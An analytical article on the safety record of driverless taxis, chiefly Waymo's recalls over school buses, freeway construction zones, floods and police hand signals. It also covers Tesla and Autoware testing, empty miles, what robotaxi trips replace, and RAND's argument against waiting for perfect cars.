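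On November 20 the district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away during the hours when children board and leave buses, and Waymo refused. The Robot Report notes that five of the incidents in the district's letter happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. There were two more violations on January 12 and 14, 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB, the independent federal board that investigates transport accidents, is still examining them.

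In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 correction was adequate, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

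That reply is encouraging but isn't conclusive. Schools were closed for part of the period, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the violation. Still, citations fell from 20 in a few months in one city to none anywhere in about eight months, while the fleet was growing. Waymo has probably fixed most of the problem, though later than it claimed.

It is also uncertain whether the cars were ever worse than people around school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week (Education Week, 2026). If the number was similar in the autumn, the 12 citations linked to the fault are fewer than one per thousand encounters. Human drivers break the school bus law too. Waymo's safety board considered how often they do before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't give the figures.

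### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The violation on January 12 had a different cause from the fault that led to Waymo's recall. At 7:55 that morning, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings, reports that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus while it was stopped. The other five presumably had human drivers, who also broke the law.

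Remote assistance lets a person make a judgement that the software can't make with confidence. The worker in Novi gave an answer, and the software did the driving. Workers can also give instructions and deal with emergencies. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica that same month, a worker in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to move to the curb.

Waymo's driving record therefore reflects both the software and its remote workers, much as ShotSpotter's accuracy depends on the employees who listen to the recordings. The car had already stopped and would have obeyed the law by waiting, so the worker's wrong answer removed a safeguard. This one case doesn't show how often workers make such mistakes, but better driving software alone might not have prevented the violation. Waymo could reduce the risk by asking a second worker before a car passes anything that might be a school bus,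 though this would add some delay.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The following April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven of its cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

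According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the error with school buses, where a rule that is usually right also overrode a more important one. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that his Waymo sped up as it drove through a construction zone in May with police chasing it, and that he and his fiancée thought they were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

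Waymo stopped freeway trips on May 19 and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered a closed area. According to the recall report, the cars began returning to freeways on June 25. Freedom Bunker (2026) dates the return to July 29, in Phoenix, so the June date may refer to driving without passengers.

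*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, despite the correction. On November 5, three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared when a Waymo tried to get past them, briefly using the shoulder. Several officers had to block it with their cruisers. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive that same day, but three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on November 9, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

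On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered areas where people and equipment were at work. Waymo answered that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries (Kelety, 2026).

Waymo's answer is true but offers limited reassurance. If each incident has a probability $h$ of ending in a collision, the probability of 11 incidents without one is $(1-h)^{11}$. This is above 5 percent for any $h$ up to about 0.24, so the record is compatible with a collision in almost one in four incidents. The real uncertainty is greater, because the calculation assumes that the incidents are independent, and three cars in the same closure are not.

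The incidents are rare per mile. Waymo's cars drive roughly 4 million miles a week, so 11 incidents in 40 days come to about one every 2 million miles. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would take more than 170 years to cover that distance. But only some of Waymo's miles were on freeways, and very few were near a closed lane. Mistakes per closure encountered would be a fairer measure, since most drivers pass rows of cones many times a year without driving between them. Calculating that rate for Waymo requires a count of the closures its cars handled correctly.

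Waymo has since stopped all driverless freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas. On November 19 it filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. As of November 30, it had found no remedy except to keep the cars off freeways, apart from continued tests with specialists behind the wheel. The California ban will last until Waymo demonstrates to the DMV that its corrections work.

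Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed California's freeway ban and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Waymo's crash record doesn't count against the ban, because the company's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. A Los Angeles Times analysis, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but its cars could still have a persistent weakness around cones.

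### Floodwater, police signals and a child in Santa Monica

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and didn't stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, while it worked on a permanent fix, used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests these restrictions were not enough.

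Waymo filed a second recall on November 19, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo had correctly stopped at an officer's signal, but passing vehicles hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that had been out of view. A person would remember that the officer was still there. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had completed a correction on November 6.

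In both cases the software detected what mattered and then handled it badly. After the freeway ban, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, similarly said that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context".

The collision in Santa Monica is less clearly a failure. In January 2026, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign near an elementary school when a nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road, between it and the one in front. A Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries. Waymo argued that its car had demonstrated the system's benefit by greatly reducing the speed of the impact.

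At 17 miles per hour a car covers about 25 feet every second, and many human drivers would probably have hit the girl too. But a careful driver who saw children getting out of cars at drop-off time might have gone more slowly. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school. The car may have reacted to the girl faster than a person would have, but it may also have been going too fast, when it should have been driving at 10 miles per hour.

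### One error in every car

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently of one another. Waymo's cars share software, so if one car mishandles a situation, the others are likely to mishandle it too. Engineers call this a correlated failure. In its recall reports on school buses, floodwater and construction zones, Waymo estimated that 100 percent of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

Suppose seven cars approach a closed lane and each has a 10 percent chance of driving into it. If the cars fail independently, the probability that all seven drive in is 0.1⁷, or one in 10 million. If instead every car's software misreads the same one in ten cone layouts, that probability is 10 percent. The average error rate is the same in both cases, with 0.7 of the seven cars making the mistake on average. But road workers would much rather face one stray car at a time than a line of seven, like the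 one on May 18.

Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can correct every car at once. Waymo installed its fix for the school-bus fault across the whole fleet in less than two weeks, faster than any city could retrain 3,000 human drivers. But the fault itself had arrived in an update, so a good record with one version of the software is weaker evidence about the next version than a person's good record is about their future driving. Shared software also makes the ranges of uncertainty around Waymo's crash rates somewhat too narrow, because they assume that crashes happen independently.

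A citywide event can stop many driverless cars at once, just as a software fault can. When a fire cut off power in parts of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stalled at dark traffic lights, blocking the streets. One emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes, and workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026). Most human drivers can work out how to take turns at a dead traffic light, though no doubt they were delayed too.

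Remote assistance is least able to help when many cars need it at the same time. In a made-up example, 1,000 cars each need one minute of a remote worker's time every two hours. That keeps about eight workers busy, so a company with 20 has plenty to spare. If a power cut makes 500 of the cars ask for help at once, the 20 workers need 25 minutes to help them all, and a car that is still waiting may block a fire engine.

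### Tesla and Autoware

Waymo's results are weak evidence about other companies' cars, which use different sensors and software. Tesla's robotaxi service uses Model Y cars, some with a human safety monitor on board, and the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. A crash count for this service would be hard to interpret without knowing how many miles the cars had driven with and without a monitor. A monitor may prevent crashes that the software would have caused, so supervised miles aren't a reliable measure of how safely the cars drive on their own.

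Tesla started paid Cybercab rides in Austin in early September 2026, and NHTSA announced an investigation within hours. The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026) describes the fleet as small, while ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles with no brakes* (2026) gives its size as about 1,000 vehicles.

The investigation concerns Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, not crashes. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which require manual controls. *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin* (Abraham, 2026) explains that NHTSA wants the technical data behind Tesla's certification and wants to know whether Tesla decided that some requirements don't apply to a car that drives itself. Tesla had until October 30 to respond.

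In October NHTSA began a separate review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*. The petition rests on one formal report, three social media reports and three video links, which is enough to justify looking into the allegation but not to establish that it is true.

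Researchers at the University of Michigan have tested a very different system, Autoware.Universe, open-source software that anyone can inspect. It is designed to drive without human help under set conditions. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first gave it something like a driving test in simulation, with 14 skills and dozens of variations of each. It failed a skill if it had a single collision in any variation.

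Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. It obeyed traffic lights and stopped for pedestrians at crosswalks without a collision. But in 79 percent of runs it hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere, and in 71 percent of runs it collided with oncoming vehicles that strayed into its lane.

The researchers then had the software drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. Crashes are so rare in normal traffic that even a simulation would take too long to produce enough of them, so the other vehicles misbehaved more often than real drivers do. To correct for this, the researchers used a method called importance sampling, which in simplified form estimates the crash rate per lap as

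$$\hat R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\,\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of laps and $c_j$ is 1 if lap $j$ ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. The events of that lap, $x_j$, have probability $p$ in ordinary traffic and $q$ in the test. If a simulated driver runs a red light 100 times as often as real drivers do, each resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash.

After this correction, Autoware had about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan have about 3 per million miles, so Autoware's rate was roughly 1,000 times as high. If Waymo's cars had crashed that often, they would have had about 800,000 crashes by the end of June 2026.

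The result might even overstate how well Autoware drives, because the researchers gave it the exact positions of all other road users instead of making it find them with cameras and other sensors. The crashes therefore came from poor decisions rather than a failure to detect other road users. For example, Autoware failed to slow for aggressive drivers entering a roundabout when it had the right of way. It also ignored other drivers' red lights when predicting what they would do, and once stopped in the middle of a junction to yield to a car facing a red light. On the other hand, human drivers may behave unrealistically in a simulation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems like Waymo's.

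The same team also tested a Tesla Model 3, running an older version of the company's Full Self-Driving software, on a test track. The tests covered two skills that Autoware had failed at in simulation: responding to a car turning left across its path and to a child-sized dummy crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The Tesla passed all ten tests. This suggests it was far better than Autoware at these two skills, but ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 percent.

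## What driverless cars change in a city besides crashes

Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is a rate per mile, so it doesn't show how many miles the company's cars add to a city's streets. Someone who would have taken the bus may call a robotaxi instead, and the car then drives empty to its next passenger. Extra traffic causes some crashes and slows everyone down. Robotaxis also affect people who drive for a living and people who can't drive.

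### How many extra miles would cancel the safety gain

On its safety page, Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by over 80 percent before it caused a net increase in crashes. That figure is correct only if the added miles carry the human crash rate. Suppose robotaxis replace $M$ miles of human driving, and their arrival also adds $A$ miles of new traffic. The gain disappears when

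$$\frac{A}{M}=\frac{h-w}{r}$$

where $h$ is the human rate of injury crashes (3.77 per million miles), $w$ is Waymo's rate (0.67) and $r$ is the rate for the added miles. If people drive the added miles, $r$ equals $h$ and the answer is 82 percent. If robotaxis drive them, $r$ equals $w$ and the answer is about 460 percent, so robotaxis would have to drive 5.6 times the miles they replaced. The estimate by IIHS of 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes gives a lower multiple of about 3.1.

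Robotaxis will probably drive most of the added miles, so Waymo's figure understates its margin. But the 80 percent reduction applies only to the miles that robotaxis replace. If they replaced 5 percent of a city's driving, extra human driving equal to about 4 percent of the total would cancel the gain.

A city centre would be gridlocked long before its traffic grew to 5.6 times its present level, so congestion is likely to become a problem well before extra crashes do.

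### Empty miles

California requires Waymo to report how far its cars drive while waiting for a request, on the way to a pick-up and with a passenger on board. Abdelhalim (2026) added up these reports from August 2023 to December 2025 in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*. They cover 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles, and the cars had a passenger on board for only about 54 percent of those miles.

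The share was 36 percent in the first month and rose as the service grew, but it has stayed between 55 and 57 percent since mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8 over the whole period. A larger fleet probably helped, because the nearest free car is then closer to the next passenger.

Abdelhalim cites an estimate that human ride-hailing drivers also have no passenger for more than 40 percent of their miles, close to Waymo's recent 43 to 45 percent. The share is lower in New York, according to *NEW STUDY*, a summary of research with Hunter College by Open Plans, a group that campaigns for less driving. New York's ride-hailing fleet drives 1.49 miles for each mile with a passenger, while Waymo in California drives 1.71. At those rates, replacing New York's fleet with Waymo's would mean 15 percent more miles for the same trips, and 45 percent more empty miles. Some of this gap may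 be due to the cities rather than the cars, since New York's passengers are closer together.

Scarce parking could make the difference larger. Waymo's cars in California spend an estimated 58 percent of their waiting time parked, which would be hard to do in Manhattan. Open Plans calculates that if they could park for only 33 percent of that time, their empty miles would rise by 37 percent. A city could reduce empty driving by setting aside waiting bays or charging for empty miles.

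### What the trips replace

Whether robotaxis reduce crashes overall depends on how their passengers would otherwise have travelled. The table below is based on 100 million robotaxi miles, 54 million of them with a passenger. At Waymo's rate, these would produce 67 injury crashes. The calculation assumes that each car trip replaced by a robotaxi would have been equally long, with no empty miles, and that passengers who would not have gone by car would have caused no injury crashes.

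| Share of passenger miles that replace private driving | Injury crashes avoided | Injury crashes by robotaxis | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 204 | 67 | −137 |
| 50% | 102 | 67 | −35 |
| 33% | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| 20% | 41 | 67 | +26 |

So robotaxis could increase injuries despite their low crash rate, if fewer than a third of their passenger miles replaced driving. The table somewhat overstates the injuries they would add, because it omits bus crashes and crashes that injure people who are walking instead of taking a robotaxi. But it also omits any effect of extra congestion on other people's crashes.

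Most of the evidence on how passengers would otherwise have travelled comes from ride-hailing with human drivers. 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, describes a study that tracked 9,600 people in California's large urban areas through a phone app. Over half of their ride-hailing trips replaced public transport, walking, cycling or carpooling, or created new vehicle miles. Public transport was the option they most often gave up, and 5.8 percent of the travel was new. If robotaxi trips followed the same pattern, a city's result would be close to the second row of the table, where safety improves by much less than one would expect from the rate per mile.

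Demand for robotaxis may not be highest where people drive most. In a Los Angeles survey reported by LAist, 91 percent of respondents travelled by private vehicle, so there is a lot of driving to replace there. But *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* found more demand in walkable areas with many jobs, where people have other ways to get around.

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026) objects that Waymo has not proved it gets people out of their own cars. It also quotes San Francisco's latest congestion report, which attributes about half the growth in congestion between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing and expects driverless services to add miles similarly. Total driving in the city has risen, but this is weak evidence against Waymo because many other things affect traffic and the fleet is still small. Our World in Data's *Track driverless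 taxi usage in California* puts Waymo's passenger travel at nearly five million miles a month in September 2025, when its trips were still only a fraction of the state's taxi trips.

Waymo cites several studies in which shared autonomous vehicles greatly reduce total driving. One car that serves ten households in turn can reduce the number of cars a city needs, but it reduces total miles driven only if strangers ride together. Waymo's trips in California have consistently averaged 1.4 passengers, which is little sign that strangers are sharing rides.

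### Sixty hours a week with a chauffeur

People might travel much more if they owned a driverless car. To test this, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 43 households in the Sacramento region a chauffeur for one or two weeks. The chauffeur drove the household's own car for up to 60 hours a week and would also run errands in it alone, while the household paid for fuel, parking and tolls. The researchers tracked the households' travel by phone and satellite and compared it with weeks without a chauffeur.

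Total vehicle miles rose by 60 percent. The chauffeur drove nearly half of the extra miles alone, often because the household had sent the car home to avoid paying for parking. Excluding these trips, the increase was 33 percent. Use of public transport fell by 70 percent, ride-hailing by 55 percent and cycling by 38 percent. Walking fell by 10 percent, which could be due to chance.

If all of this driving had injury crashes at Waymo's rate, the households would still have had about 72 percent fewer injury crashes than before. This assumption is generous because Waymo's rate excludes freeways and trips of over 50 miles rose by 81 percent.

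The sample was small and unusual. Only 50 of the 862 invited households signed up, and 88 percent of participants had a university degree. Some may have used the chauffeur more because they knew he or she would leave within two weeks, though others might have travelled even more if the car had been available day and night.

A robotaxi passenger also has to pay for every ride and can't send the car on errands. Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) also predicts that robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars will affect congestion quite differently. The 60 percent figure is therefore more useful as a warning about driverless cars that people may buy later than as an estimate of Waymo's current effect.

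### Passengers who can't drive and drivers who are paid to

Extra miles can also be a benefit. In the chauffeur experiment, retired people's households increased their driving by 121 percent, the most of any group. Older and disabled participants told Harb and colleagues that they could travel at night, go further and stop planning their day around a bus timetable. Judged only by traffic, the worst result in the study was a household that increased its miles by 700 percent. It included a disabled person and an elderly person who normally commuted by public transport.

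But a chauffeur can also help a passenger to the door or fold a wheelchair, which a robotaxi can't do. A blind passenger has to find the right robotaxi at the kerb without a driver calling out. The experiment therefore shows how much some people would gain from being driven, but not how much of that gain a robotaxi can provide.

Paid drivers may also lose work. In a national survey of 4,631 adults, about 85 percent of Americans expected widespread driverless cars to cause job losses, according to The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026). The survey measured public expectations, not actual changes in jobs or pay, but the fear already influences policy. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* reports that unions of ride-hailing drivers do much of the lobbying for tighter limits, and a City Journal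 opinion article calls concern about jobs the main reason New York still bans driverless taxis.

Robotaxis in California covered five million passenger miles in September 2025, or roughly 1.4 million trips at about 3.5 miles each. Assuming a full-time driver completes 400 trips a month, that is the work of about 3,500 drivers. The actual loss of driving work was presumably smaller, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, walked or taken a bus. But Waymo has grown since, and drivers who keep working may earn less per hour as they compete for fewer fares. Comparing drivers' hourly earnings in similar cities with and without robotaxis would help measure the effect on pay.

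The effect on jobs also depends on which trips robotaxis replace. A driver loses a fare when a robotaxi replaces an Uber trip, but not when it replaces a trip in a private car. The safety gain from replacing Uber trips may also be smaller, if professional drivers crash less than average.

Crash statistics also omit delays. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* notes that the IIHS comparison leaves out robotaxis that park in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles. The one emergency vehicle stuck during San Francisco's power cut is too little evidence to tell whether robotaxis delay fire engines and buses more often than double-parked vans do. Cities could investigate this by using location records from their fire engines and buses to count the minutes lost behind each kind of vehicle. Even a short blockage can waste a lot of time, since a two-minute delay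 to a bus with 50 passengers adds up to 100 minutes of lost time.

### RAND's case against waiting

If driverless cars will eventually prevent most crashes, regulators have to decide how safe they must be before the public can use them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) makes a well-known case for allowing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared early and late introduction in 500 possible futures. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every future, and in the short term in most of them.

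| | Introduce early | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, compared with people | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Time until driverless cars drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars are 90 percent safer than people by 2035. A simplified formula shows where the difference comes from. If $D$ people a year would die without driverless cars, and these cars drive a share $a$ of all miles with a death rate lower by a fraction $s$, they save

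$$L = D\,a\,s$$

lives a year, provided that total miles stay the same. With 37,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10 percent safer and drive 1 percent of the miles save 37 people. Cars that are 90 percent safer and drive 80 percent of the miles save about 26,600. The slightly safer cars themselves therefore save few lives. RAND's result depends on early introduction bringing the later, much larger savings forward.

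The main reason to expect this is that the software improves with experience on the road, so it improves faster when more cars are in use. The model in Kalra and Groves (2017), *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, also depends on assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars, how the cars change demand for travel, and how far companies can upgrade them after introduction. Waymo's ability to correct its whole fleet within weeks is evidence that such upgrades are possible, although one of its updates introduced the school-bus fault.

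The assumption about learning is easier to question. If developers could improve their software nearly as fast in simulation and with safety drivers, the wait for a much better car would be shorter than 20 years. The agreement among 500 scenarios doesn't settle this, because they all come from the same model. Kalra's husband also ran Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and said neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

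Kalra herself pointed out that a crash could provoke a backlash that halts the industry and costs more lives than a delay would, so the best time to deploy the cars is probably somewhere between the two extremes. Something like this happened to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a woman about 20 feet after a human driver had hit her, and Cruise stopped operating later that year.

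Waymo cites RAND's work to explain why it doesn't wait for perfection, but its cars are already far more than 10 percent safer than people on the streets where it operates. The argument against waiting now matters more for newer companies and harder conditions. Regulators can also choose something between approval and delay, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving on city streets.

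Zipper (2026), a critic of the industry's safety claims, says supporters imply that rules which slow driverless cars in effect kill people. RAND's model doesn't justify that conclusion about every rule. A requirement to report miles or stay out of closed lanes might slow expansion slightly while preventing the kind of crash that stops it altogether.

### Whether the average driver is too low a bar

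RAND measured safety against the average human driver, and that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Goodall (2021) describes a car that only matches it as "somewhere between drunk and sober". Passengers who never drink and drive could be less safe in such a car than driving themselves. This is a strong objection to approving a car that is 10 percent safer than average, but a much weaker one to approving Waymo's cars, which remain much safer than human drivers even when half of all human crashes are excluded.

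A taxi passenger might prefer a comparison with professional drivers. The Hunter College researchers and Open Plans have retracted a July 2026 safety analysis in which they claimed that Waymo had 1.5 times as many crashes with deaths or serious injuries per mile as New York's ride-hailing drivers. They retracted it because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. The claim was weak anyway because it relied on three Waymo crashes, so a single incident made up a third of the case, as the transport newsletter Changing Lanes pointed out. Waymo says no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers would allow a proper comparison across a wide range of crashes.

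Streetsblog USA argues that being much safer than human drivers may still be too low a standard for driverless cars, because cities have a safer alternative in public transport. It cites a researcher who says American drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers, so better buses and trains could save more lives while also reducing traffic.

The usual reply is that a new technology should be judged against what people use now. In *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), the head of GHSA, the association of state road safety offices, says Americans have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting more than 36,000 road deaths a year. He wants "progress, not perfection" to be the standard, as it was for seat belts and airbags. Waymo adds that cities don't have to choose between its cars and safer roads, because private investors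 pay for the cars and safer roads would help them too.

That answers the objection about money but not the one about space, because robotaxis use the same lanes and kerbs as buses. A city that wants both robotaxis and buses could keep robotaxis out of bus lanes and charge them for miles driven without passengers. Harb and colleagues also recommend limits on empty trips, with allowances for older, disabled and low-income people, who have the most to gain from being driven.
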